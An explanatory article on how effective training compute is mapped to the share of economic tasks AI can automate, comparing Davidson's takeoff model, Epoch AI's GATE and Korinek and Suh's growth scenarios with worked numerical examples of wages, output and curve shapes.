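# How training compute maps to the share of economic tasks AI can automate

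## What the mapping connects and how its two sides are defined

Several models of artificial intelligence and economic growth contain a function that links the computation used to train the largest AI system to the share of human work that AI can do. The input, effective compute, is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The output, the automatable share, is a fraction between 0 and 1, usually written f. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this the "automation function" in *GATE* (2025), its simulation model of the world economy. Much of the approach comes from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report on how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. A curve that is about right under one definition of the input or output can be far off under another.

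### Effective compute

AI developers count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. In training, an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the system does well on its training data. Inference means running the finished system. Training is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once and can then copy the parameters for almost nothing, while inference costs money with every use.

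The automation function takes as input the compute used in the largest training run to date, because that run determines what the best system can do. Within limits, more inference can make up for a smaller training run, for example when a system produces many answers and keeps the best one.

Davidson writes the effective compute in a training run as a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

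The H100, for example, Nvidia's leading AI chip when Epoch AI wrote *GATE*, cost about $30,000 and performed about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year. That is roughly 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar. A developer who spends $1 billion on these chips and runs them for a year gets about 10^27 FLOP, and in practice less, since cooling, networking and electricity also cost money. If the developer's algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, which is Davidson's illustration for 2025, the run amounts to 10^28 effective FLOP. If the next run has twice the budget, chips with 1.5 times the FLOP per dollar and algorithms twice as efficient, effective compute rises sixfold, to 6 × 10^28.

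The automation function doesn't depend on which of the factors grew, but the cost of reaching a given level of automation does, because better software makes every chip already in use more valuable, while better hardware helps only with new purchases.

The figure of 10^28 FLOP depends on its base year, because it assumes 2020 algorithms. With 2025 as the base year, the same run is 10^27 effective FLOP, and an estimate that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP becomes 10^35. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, moving the base year by two years changes every such estimate by a factor of 36. Davidson uses "10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms" to mean that experts in 2020 could have trained the system with that much compute if they had also had roughly two to five years to experiment with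 it. This can't be tested, so the figure remains a judgement.

Using a single multiplier for software is a simplification that may cause serious errors. Around 2017–2018, AI researchers replaced LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer. The gain was large, and according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it grows as models scale up. If so, no fixed ratio describes the gain, and an estimate from small models will understate it for large training runs. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that its framework misses such effects and leaves out the supply and quality of training data.

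Researchers can also map effective compute to outputs other than a share of work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same input, training FLOP times an algorithmic multiplier, but its output is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Researchers can estimate a time horizon from one set of test tasks. Estimating a share of all human work is more ambitious, and the result depends on what one counts as a task.

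### Tasks and their weights

Davidson restricts the function to cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes parts of manual jobs. In the notes to the Open Philanthropy edition of the report, he gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include seeing and hearing the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do second by second. Only the purely physical labour is excluded.

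Economists often start from O*NET, a United States database that lists the tasks of each occupation. One of the top entries for economists is teaching the theories and methods of economics. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks such entries into smaller "atomistic" tasks, including recalling theories, preparing slides, grading problem sets and reading the expressions on students' faces. This finer division helps account for the new tasks that economies keep inventing. For example, writing prompts for AI systems is a new task at the level of O*NET, but Korinek and Suh see it as a recombination of old atomistic tasks (define the desired output, draft, read, evaluate, decide whether to try again). The list of atomistic tasks can therefore stay fixed while jobs change. However, nobody has compiled such a list, so the data on what AI can do come at the coarser level.

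The automatable share also depends on how tasks are weighted. In a hypothetical office with ten tasks, AI can do four. Those four take up 30% of working hours but only 20% of the wage bill, because junior staff do them. The automatable share is therefore 40% by count, 30% by hours and 20% by value. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. Fixing the year matters because once AI does a task cheaply, the task's share of total spending tends to fall. If the weights were kept current, that fall would partly offset the rise in the measured share as AI automated more tasks.

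Because tasks are weighted by value, the percentages can also be roughly converted into money. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half went to human labour, so AI that automates 20% of the work is worth about $10 trillion a year, and 1% is worth about $0.5 trillion. Davidson grants that the $10 trillion figure is a little high in one respect, because many tasks have a physical component.

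In *GATE*, Epoch AI represents tasks as a continuum from 0 to 1. All tasks enter production symmetrically and start with the same amount of labour, so any given share of tasks initially accounts for the same share of hours. *GATE* does not separate cognitive from manual work, so a value of 20% refers to all labour, whereas Davidson's 20% refers only to cognitive labour. If cognitive tasks made up 70% of the value of all work, for example, Davidson's 20% would be 14% of all work by value.

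### Can perform, can readily automate, has automated

The share of tasks AI can automate differs depending on whether "automate" means that AI can perform a task in a test, that firms could hand the task over to it, or that they have already done so. For example, an AI system might handle insurance claims as accurately as a clerk in a test, but insurers might be unable to hand the work over to it, or might be able to but not have done so.

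Davidson uses the middle one, under which AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to engineering and workflow, and could finish them within one year if they made them a priority. A system that needs three years of integration work fails this standard however well it scores in tests. Davidson separates readily *performing* a task, for which one running copy is enough, from readily *automating* it, which requires enough inference compute to replace everybody who now does it. The distinction usually changes the simulation results by less than a year, because inference compute is rarely the constraint.

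What AI does in practice can lag well behind what it could do. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess is that it will take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson expects actual deployment to take about ten years to climb from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, assuming that the AI systems remain under human control.

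The readings are easy to mix up, as an example from Davidson's own work shows. Estimates of annual AI revenue at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, far below the $0.5 trillion that corresponds to 1% of tasks, and Davidson took this as a sign that AI could not yet readily automate even 1%. But revenue measures what customers have already bought. The inference is sound only if profitable uses are adopted quickly, and the forecast of a ten-year deployment suggests that they might not be.

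Even "has automated" can mean different things. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that since August 2026 its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and has taken part in more than 90% of it. Either figure could be used as the automated share of that work. The 26% is closer to the growth models' definition, in which an automated task no longer needs human labour.

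### Why output depends on the share

Growth models need a share of tasks because they treat production as a set of tasks that have to be combined. Korinek and Suh place their model in a line that runs from Zeira (1998) to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018): people can do every task, and capital, i.e. machines including computers, can do the automated ones as well. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the approach to AI and growth. Technical progress, on this view, moves tasks from the group that only people can do into the group that machines can do too. Korinek and Suh combine the tasks with the formula

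Y = A × [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, A is overall productivity, y(i) is the amount of task i that gets done, and Φ describes how the tasks are distributed. The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which states how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally set it below one, so that the tasks complement each other and a shortage of one holds back the whole.

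The effect of automation on output depends heavily on σ. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and output starts at 1. If the supply of the automated half then grows a hundredfold while human work in the other half stays the same, total output rises to only 1.98 with σ = 0.5, and no further increase in that supply can push it past 2. With σ = 2, output rises to about 30 and has no ceiling.

By default, *GATE* assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks at no cost. The opposite extreme is that they cannot move at all. In the example with σ = 0.5, free movement doubles the labour on the unautomated half and raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. If AI could do 90% of the tasks instead of 50%, the ceiling with free movement would be 100. So when tasks complement each other, adding more AI labour to tasks already automated soon stops raising output much, and most of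 the further gain comes from a rise in f.

Economists describe these two kinds of change as margins. The extensive margin is which tasks AI can do, and it depends mainly on training compute. The intensive margin is how much AI labour goes into each of those tasks, and it depends on inference compute. Epoch AI measures the intensive margin in "digital workers", the inference compute allotted to a task divided by the compute needed to match one human worker at it. If matching one worker on a task takes 10^15 effective FLOP per second and a firm allots 10^18, the firm has a thousand digital workers on that task. It has none on a task the system can't do. The automation function describes only the extensive margin.

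### A landscape under rising water

The picture behind the function comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described a "landscape of human competence" in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. Advancing computer performance is water that slowly floods the land. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to drown the lowlands half a century earlier, had reached the foothills by the time of writing, and would cover the peaks within another half century.

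Height in this landscape represents how hard a task is for machines, which can differ greatly from how hard it is for people. Korinek and Suh note that an addition takes one FLOP on a computer, while the human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Seeing feels effortless to people but takes a lot of computation.

Each task can be assigned a threshold, the smallest amount of effective compute at which AI can do it. The automatable share at compute C is the total weight of all tasks whose thresholds are at or below C, so the automation function is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its inverse gives the compute that any particular task requires, and Epoch AI uses this inverse to assign a requirement to each task in *GATE*.

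If ten tasks have equal weight, and two have thresholds at 10^27 effective FLOP, five at 10^29 and three at 10^33, then a training run of 10^28 effective FLOP gives a share of 20%. Ten times more compute raises the share to 70%, where it stays until compute reaches 10^33 and the last three tasks can be automated. The effect of a tenfold increase therefore depends on how many tasks have thresholds within the next order of magnitude. With thousands of tasks, the steps blur into a curve. Thresholds spread evenly over the orders of magnitude give a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a cluster in the middle gives an S-shape, and a long tail of very high thresholds gives a curve that keeps rising without reaching 100%.

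Researchers measure computing power differently. Moravec uses processing speed, Korinek and Suh use the compute needed to execute a task, and Davidson and Epoch AI use the effective compute of the largest training run. A task can take a lot of compute to learn but little to carry out, so a distribution of thresholds from one of these models can't be used in another without a conversion rule.

The mapping also assumes that each task's automation threshold is fixed. Davidson acknowledges that whether AI can take over a task may depend on whether neighbouring tasks have already been automated, but leaves this out of the model. Thresholds are also higher if AI must be able to "readily automate" a task rather than just "perform" it, and the increase probably differs between tasks. Fitting a limited system into part of a job often means redesigning the job around it, whereas a system that can do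 the whole job needs less redesign. Davidson infers that significant partial automation may then require nearly as much capability as full automation. In Moravec's landscape, the "readily" standard would raise the lowlands (the easier tasks) more than the peaks, so automation would start later and then spread quickly.

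## Growth theory: tasks ranked by the compute they need

Korinek and Suh model the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their growth model, machines take over tasks in order of the compute each one needs. Wages can rise forever in this model if there are always enough harder tasks left, but if there is a hardest task, machines reach it on a definite date and wages collapse before then.

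### Two regions: labour scarce, labour no longer scarce

In the model, i stands for the complexity of an atomistic task, meaning the compute needed to carry it out, and Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity i or less. The automation index I marks the hardest task that machines can do. The automatable share is therefore Φ(I), or Φ for short. Korinek and Suh let the index grow exponentially:

I = I₀ × e^(gt)

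They take the growth rate g as given and motivate it with Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. The logarithm of I then rises by the same amount every year, so a plot of the automatable share against time has the same shape as a plot against the logarithm of compute.

In an automated task, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. What matters for wages is how thinly each is spread. If the economy has K units of capital and L units of labour, each automated task gets K/Φ of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−Φ) of labour. As long as the first figure is larger, labour is scarce. Firms then use people only where machines can't do the job, wages exceed the return on capital, and output is

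Y = A × [ K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

where A is productivity and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Once the automatable share reaches K/(K+L), there are too few human-only tasks to keep labour scarce. Some people now work alongside machines in automated tasks, output is simply A × (K + L), and a worker earns what a unit of capital earns, namely A. This happens before full automation, and the threshold doesn't depend on σ.

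The simulations start with an automatable share of 0.608, 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour, σ = 0.5 and A = 0.5. Korinek and Suh chose the first two values so that labour initially receives 66% of income. The 60.8% therefore covers everything that capital of any kind does. It isn't an estimate of what AI can do, so it can't be compared with Davidson's 20%.

With these values the formula gives a starting wage of about 1.40, against a floor of 0.5. If capital stayed at 4.6 while automation continued, the wage would fall to 0.92 when 75% of tasks can be automated and reach the floor at 82%. With nine units of capital, labour would stay scarce and the wage would stay above the floor until 90%. This is why Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

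Wages can fall with little warning. In an example with ten units of capital and σ = 0.2, wages rise steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated. Once automation reaches about 83%, they begin to fall and lose about 85% of their value. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that the threshold is far away.

### Four scenarios

For tasks of unlimited complexity, Korinek and Suh use a Pareto distribution:

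Φ(i) = 1 − i^(−λ)

Each tenfold increase in compute then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, so the unautomated share shrinks at the constant rate λg per year and never reaches zero. A small λ means a thick tail, with many very hard tasks.

For tasks of limited complexity, they use

Φ(i) = 1 − (1 − log i / log I_max)^β

with β = 1, which simplifies to log i / log I_max. This is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, the shape that *GATE* also uses. The argument for an upper limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so the tasks people can do must have finite complexity too. Korinek and Suh choose I_max so that the index reaches it after T years. The date of full automation is thus something they put into the model: they take 20 years and 5 years from the range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI.

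| Scenario | Distribution of complexity | Pace | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto | Unautomated share shrinks 1% a year | Rise almost in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Full automation in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Full automation in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Mixture of bounded and Pareto | Fast at first, then slow | Collapse, then recover from around year 9 |

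In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, the bout of automation, the tail stands for tasks that people keep doing for legal or cultural reasons. Labour stops being scarce because machines take over many tasks before much capital has built up, and it becomes scarce again once capital catches up. An earlier article, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), presented only the other three scenarios and gave each a probability above 10%.

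The business-as-usual and baseline AGI scenarios differ in their early pace of automation as well as in the tail of hardest tasks. Under business as usual, the unautomated share starts at 39.2% and shrinks by 1% a year, so it takes about 70 years to halve. The automatable share initially rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with about 2 points in the baseline AGI scenario.

The speed of automation and the thickness of the tail are hard to separate in this model. Korinek and Suh say in one version of the abstract that lasting wage growth requires a sufficiently thick tail, and in the version published by the National Bureau of Economic Research that it requires sufficiently slow automation. Under a Pareto distribution the two conditions are equivalent, because only the product λg matters. With their parameter values, capital can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. If the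 unautomated share shrinks faster than that, wages fall to the floor even though the tail is infinite. If it shrinks by 12% a year, wages grow by 12% and output by 18%. If it shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so a rate of 1% produces the familiar 2% growth.

Other assumptions can also overturn the result. When Korinek and Suh add a factor in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of output, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automating research has the opposite effect on wages, because it raises productivity A and with it the wage floor. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a later restatement, Korinek still calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between the scenarios. That fairly describes how they were set up, but the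 outcome depends on saving, the growth of compute and the supply of fixed factors as well as on the tail of the distribution.

Korinek and Suh also account for tasks that machines can do but society may choose not to automate, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They add another distribution, Ψ, for the tasks that people choose to automate, which can never exceed Φ. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would start holding automation back in year 14. Wages would then keep growing exponentially, but the economy would eventually forgo almost all of its potential output.

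### How far wages fall

The size of the wage collapse is less certain than the mechanism behind it. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 survey revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek show that present-day data can't determine the wage after full automation, because economists can measure how productive labour is now, when tasks complement each other, but not how productive a worker will be when machines are perfect substitutes. With σ = 0.5, doubling one parameter of the production function and adjusting another to compensate fits today's economy exactly as well but quadruples the predicted wage after full automation.

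*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a milder conclusion for wages, though not for labour's share of income. In its model, replacing one unit of human work of type ω takes α(ω) units of compute. AGI makes every α(ω) finite, but doesn't make automation worthwhile everywhere. All "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall, is eventually automated. Some "supplementary" work, perhaps arts and crafts or hospitality, may stay with people because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

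Wages in this economy can't exceed the value of the compute that would replace the worker. Restrepo finds that they stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, but labour's share of income still goes to zero as compute keeps growing. The human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, by the estimates Restrepo cites, while all computers together might one day reach 10^54. The main difference from Korinek and Suh is that a hard task still takes a lot of compute after machines have learned to do it, so a high threshold protects a worker's pay even after machines have passed it.

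### Three curves through the same two points

These scenarios use Pareto and log-linear curves, and others have fitted a logistic curve to AI research work. All three curves could have AI doing 20% of tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and 99% at 10^36, for example, and still differ widely in between.

The log-linear curve gains 79 percentage points over four orders of magnitude, or 19.75 points per order of magnitude. At 10^34 it has risen by 39.5 points, to 59.5%. Below 10^32, it falls to zero just under 10^31.

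The logistic curve is easiest to work out in odds, the automatable share divided by the unautomated share, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by the same number. The odds rise from 20/80, or 0.25, at 10^32 to 99/1 at 10^36, a factor of 396. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies them by √396, about 19.9. At 10^34 the odds are 4.97, a share of 83%. At 10^30 they are 0.25/19.9, or 0.0126, a share of just over 1%.

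On the Pareto curve, the unautomated share of tasks falls from 80% at 10^32 to 1% at 10^36. That is a factor of 80 over four orders of magnitude, so two orders of magnitude reduce the share by a factor of √80, or about 8.9. At 10^34, 8.9% of tasks remain and AI can do 91%. Extending the curve two orders of magnitude below 10^32 would give an impossible unautomated share of 716%, so the curve has to start at about 10^31.8, where AI can do none of the tasks.

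| Effective compute (FLOP) | Log-linear | Logistic | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10^31 | under 1% | 5% | 0% |
| 10^32 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10^33 | 40% | 53% | 73% |
| 10^34 | 60% | 83% | 91% |
| 10^35 | 79% | 96% | 97% |
| 10^36 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10^38 | 100% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

Each curve implies a different spread of task thresholds. Under the log-linear curve, every order of magnitude between 10^31 and 10^36 contains the same share of tasks, with none outside that range. The logistic curve has a bell-shaped cluster of thresholds around 10^32.9, with a few far below and a few far above. The Pareto curve has more than half of its thresholds at the start of its range, between 10^32 and 10^33, and each further order of magnitude contains about a third as many as the one before.

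The curves differ most in the middle, where the economy changes fastest. At 10^33 the gap between log-linear and Pareto is 33 percentage points. Someone who knew both fixed points could tell the shapes apart after one more order of magnitude of compute. But nobody knows the upper point, so a steep rise from 20% could fit either a Pareto curve or the middle of a logistic one.

Above 99% automation, the logistic curve behaves much like a Pareto curve. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the unautomated share by about 4.5 under the logistic and by 3 under the Pareto, so neither ever reaches 100%. A logistic curve therefore belongs with Korinek and Suh's unbounded distributions, and any date for "full automation" based on one must refer to a cut-off such as 99%.

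An infinite tail of this kind would do little to support wages. The Pareto curve in the example has λ = 0.48. In Korinek and Suh's model, with effective training compute in place of the compute needed to carry out tasks, that curve implies that the unautomated share shrinks by more than 18% a year once compute grows by more than 46% a year. Epoch AI estimates that software improvements alone increase effective compute about sixfold a year, which would shrink the unautomated share by 57% a year. For business as usual to continue at that rate of compute growth, the tail would have to be so extraordinarily thick that each tenfold increase in compute automated only 1.3% of the remaining tasks.

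### Do tasks fall in one order?

All these curves put tasks in a single order from easy to hard, but AI systems are strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. This mismatch is a limited problem, because each task still has a compute threshold as long as AI systems never lose an ability when compute grows.

However, the order of the thresholds needs to be stable. Two developers could use the same amount of compute but train for different tasks. Out of ten tasks of equal weight, a system trained on software might do tasks 1 to 4, while one trained on office work might do tasks 3 to 6. Each system would cover 40% of the tasks, but together they would cover 60%. The share of tasks AI can do would then depend on what developers train for, so compute alone couldn't predict it.

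Benchmark scores suggest that general ability matters more than specialisation, at least on tests. Researchers look for the single underlying score that explains the most variation between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that score explains 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually find for general intelligence in people. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found 66% across 591 models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), such a score explains 79.4% of the variation among current frontier models, so the pattern doesn't come only from comparing old, weak models with new, strong ones.

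The high numbers may partly reflect a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) makes this argument about its own figure of 75%, across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Epoch AI also cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second component in the scores, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. A single ranking thus works tolerably well for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, but extending it to nursing or plumbing is a much bigger step.

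It may also be impossible to tell from descriptions of tasks how they rank. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans 2026) describes an AI system that has scattered points of knowledge and has to guess in the gaps between them, so it can be right on one question and wrong on another that looks almost the same. Gans compares this to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the way on the long ones and so experiences an average of 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long ones still make up 80% of the crossing.

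Scaling makes a system more reliable everywhere, but its reliability still varies from case to case. One entry in a task list such as O*NET may therefore contain cases with very different compute thresholds for automation. An AI system that handles 95% of the cases may still not replace a worker if nobody can tell in advance which 5% it will get wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also ranks tasks by how hard they are to execute and measure, but adds a separate cost for people who check the output, which can rise as qualified checkers become scarce. Tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to check would then be automated late in practice.

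Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) pose a deeper challenge in *Data-Driven Automation* by replacing the compute ranking with data. In their model, machines improve at a task as the economy produces data about that task or related ones. Data from a law firm's cases help automate legal work but may not help automate surgery. Automation can then spread quickly through a core of closely connected, data-rich sectors while the rest of the economy still relies on people.

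With a fixed capital stock, Farboodi and colleagues find that the share of tasks left to labour eventually declines as a power of time, which is much slower than the exponential decline under Korinek and Suh's Pareto distribution. For example, if the share halves between year 10 and year 20, an exponential decline would bring it to 1/128 of its year-10 level by year 80, while a decline in proportion to 1/t would bring it to 1/8. People keep the remaining tasks because machines do them too inefficiently to be profitable, so this slow decline would occur even if AI could do every task in a test.

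Differences between cognitive and physical work, by contrast, fit within the single ranking, though they may leave a wide gap in it. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes 10^21 FLOP and replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14. With compute growing by 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and labour keeps about half of all income in between. The dates mean little, because Bara pairs the world's entire AI compute with the labour of only about half a million people. The delay of roughly 80 years follows only from the gap of seven orders of magnitude and the slow growth of compute. If compute grew tenfold a year, the delay would be seven years.

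### New tasks

Korinek and Suh answer the objection that economies keep inventing new work by arguing that new work recombines old atomistic tasks. This is plausible for their example of prompt writing but weaker as a claim about automation, because a system that can do each piece may still fail at the whole. If a job has 100 steps and AI has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the job without a mistake only 37% of the time. A new combination can therefore have a much higher compute threshold than any of its parts, and a supply of ever longer combinations would look like a new tail of compute-intensive tasks.

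Trammell and Korinek concede part of the objection. They warn that anyone who extrapolates from the share of O*NET tasks automated so far may badly underestimate how far away full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks continue to appear. They also suggest that much new work is specialisation, since most white-collar professions descend from what people once called a "scribe" or a "philosopher". Their main reply is that humans have a finite set of cognitive and physical capabilities, so once machines have all of them, they can do any new task that people can do.

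That reply supports a bounded distribution and holds even for problems of unlimited difficulty. To replace an economist, an AI system only has to do the job as well for less money, and what the economist can do is limited. The system doesn't have to forecast recessions perfectly, which no one can do with any amount of compute.

Some economists doubt that even unlimited complexity would protect labour. Trammell and Korinek point out that high wages are a reason to automate. If machines could do a job at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, applies this to Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario and concludes that labour's share of income could fall there too. The only reason their simulations don't show this is that machines in the model can't do tasks beyond the automation index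 at any price. Korinek and Suh have not since changed this, and Korinek's page at the Darden School of Business still lists the March 2024 working paper as the current version.

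## Simulation: Davidson's model of the path from 20% to 100% of tasks

Korinek and Suh take the growth of computing power as given. Davidson instead builds a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in which automation speeds up that growth. AI systems that do part of the work of chip designers and AI researchers help produce better chips and algorithms. "Takeoff" means the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as driverless cars could account for it, and 50% was too high because AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

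### The curve

In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them at 10^36, both with 2020 algorithms. The effective FLOP gap is the distance between these two levels, which is four orders of magnitude in this scenario. It expresses how much harder the hardest tasks are for AI than the easiest 20%. Davidson considers a gap of about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, based on weak evidence that includes brain sizes and early language models.

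The model derives the rest of the curve from these two numbers, by a method that Davidson calls "pretty hacky" in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. The code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and adds three and a half more steps below the 20% mark. It then assigns a few shares to fixed positions and draws straight lines between them. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, each step is a factor of about 3.7 in compute, which gives these values:

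| Share of tasks | Steps below full automation | Effective FLOP needed | Points gained per tenfold increase, up to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 10^30.0 | 8.8 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 10^30.6 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 10^31.1 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 7 | 10^32.0 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 10^33.7 | 21.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 10^36.0 | none |

Davidson's curve gets steeper until it reaches 100%. It therefore differs from a log-linear curve, which has a constant slope, a Pareto curve, which is steepest at the start, and a logistic curve, which flattens near the top. Above 20%, though, it is close to log-linear. At 10^34 effective FLOP it gives 56%, while a straight line from 20% to 100% would give 60%.

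In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected a gradual transition in which each order of magnitude of compute unlocks more tasks than the last, because each recent one seemed to have unlocked very few. This supports a slow start, but it gives no reason for the curve to keep steepening up to the hardest tasks, and a long tail of very hard tasks would flatten it. Davidson listed the question of whether such a tail exists among the appendices he had yet to write.

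Convenience also influenced the lower end of the model, where the stretch from about 1% to 20% of tasks is half as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess was that it is at least as wide, but a wider stretch conflicts with the evidence in scenarios where full automation is easy. If full automation took only 10^30 FLOP and both stretches covered four orders of magnitude, AI could have done 1% of tasks at about 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already carried out training runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, yet AI revenue was nowhere near the $500 billion a year that 1% of tasks is worth.

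Research tasks have slightly lower thresholds than tasks in the rest of the economy. In Davidson's illustration, AI may already have automated 40% of the tasks in hardware and software research by the time it can automate 20% of all cognitive tasks. On the curve above, the research thresholds would then be about one-fourteenth of the general ones.

The model also has a curve for the inference compute tasks need. With 2020 algorithms, the hardest tasks need 10^17 FLOP per second, and tasks at the 20% mark need 10^15. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes this gap narrower than the training gap partly because a system that takes ten times as much compute to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train.

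### One turn of the loop

At each time step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute in the largest training run. It uses the curve to find the share of tasks AI can automate, then checks whether there is enough inference compute to replace the workers doing them. The share then enters three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, each function combines capital, labour and effective compute, and the outputs determine the capital, compute and automation available at the next step. Workforce size and general productivity follow preset paths.

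Better algorithms and better chips therefore increase the next training run directly, and a larger economy increases it by providing more money to spend on training.

Human investment drives most of the early progress. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, the fraction of the world's chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Labour and capital in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the number of people in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. The model converts this effort into progress at rates fitted to past data. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Both rates decline as technology approaches physical limits.

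A simplified version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which leaves out bottlenecks between tasks, shows how AI takes over from human investment:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the automated share of research tasks. When f is 0.2, ten times as much AI compute raises the research input by only 58%. When f is 0.8, the same increase in compute raises the research input more than sixfold. If C grows at 100% a year and L at 25%, AI adds as much to the growth of research as the planned expansion of human effort once f reaches 25%. Davidson thinks bottlenecks move this point to about 35%. Even below that point, the automation curve matters because it determines when investors recognize AI's potential.

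Once AI can do research tasks, the model also treats each AI researcher as about 60 times as productive as a human one. Davidson gets this figure by multiplying three factors: 10 for faster thinking, 3 for working around the clock and 2 for motivation. These factors are judgements, as are many of the simulation's other inputs.

With Davidson's best guesses, by the time anyone can afford the training run of 10^36 effective FLOP otherwise needed for full automation, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting system. He estimates that using this abundant compute to get more out of a weaker system could lower the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this effect in the model brings full automation forward by about five years.

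### What partial automation does to output

The effect of automation on output follows from the production function in the first section. Suppose people do all the tasks and output is 1. AI then takes over a share x, and the workers it displaces spread out evenly over the remaining tasks. Each of these now gets 1/(1−x) times as much labour as before. If AI raises output on the automated tasks by the same factor, total output rises to

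minimum output = 1/(1−x)

AI can do at least this well, because otherwise it would not pay to move all the workers out of those tasks.

The upper limit applies when AI produces unlimited amounts of every automated task. Total output then depends only on the tasks that people still do. With ρ = (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution and ρ is negative, the production function becomes

maximum output = [ (1−x) × (1/(1−x))^ρ ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

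Davidson's best guess is ρ = −0.5, which corresponds to σ = 2/3 and an exponent of 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum.

| Share automated | Minimum output | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
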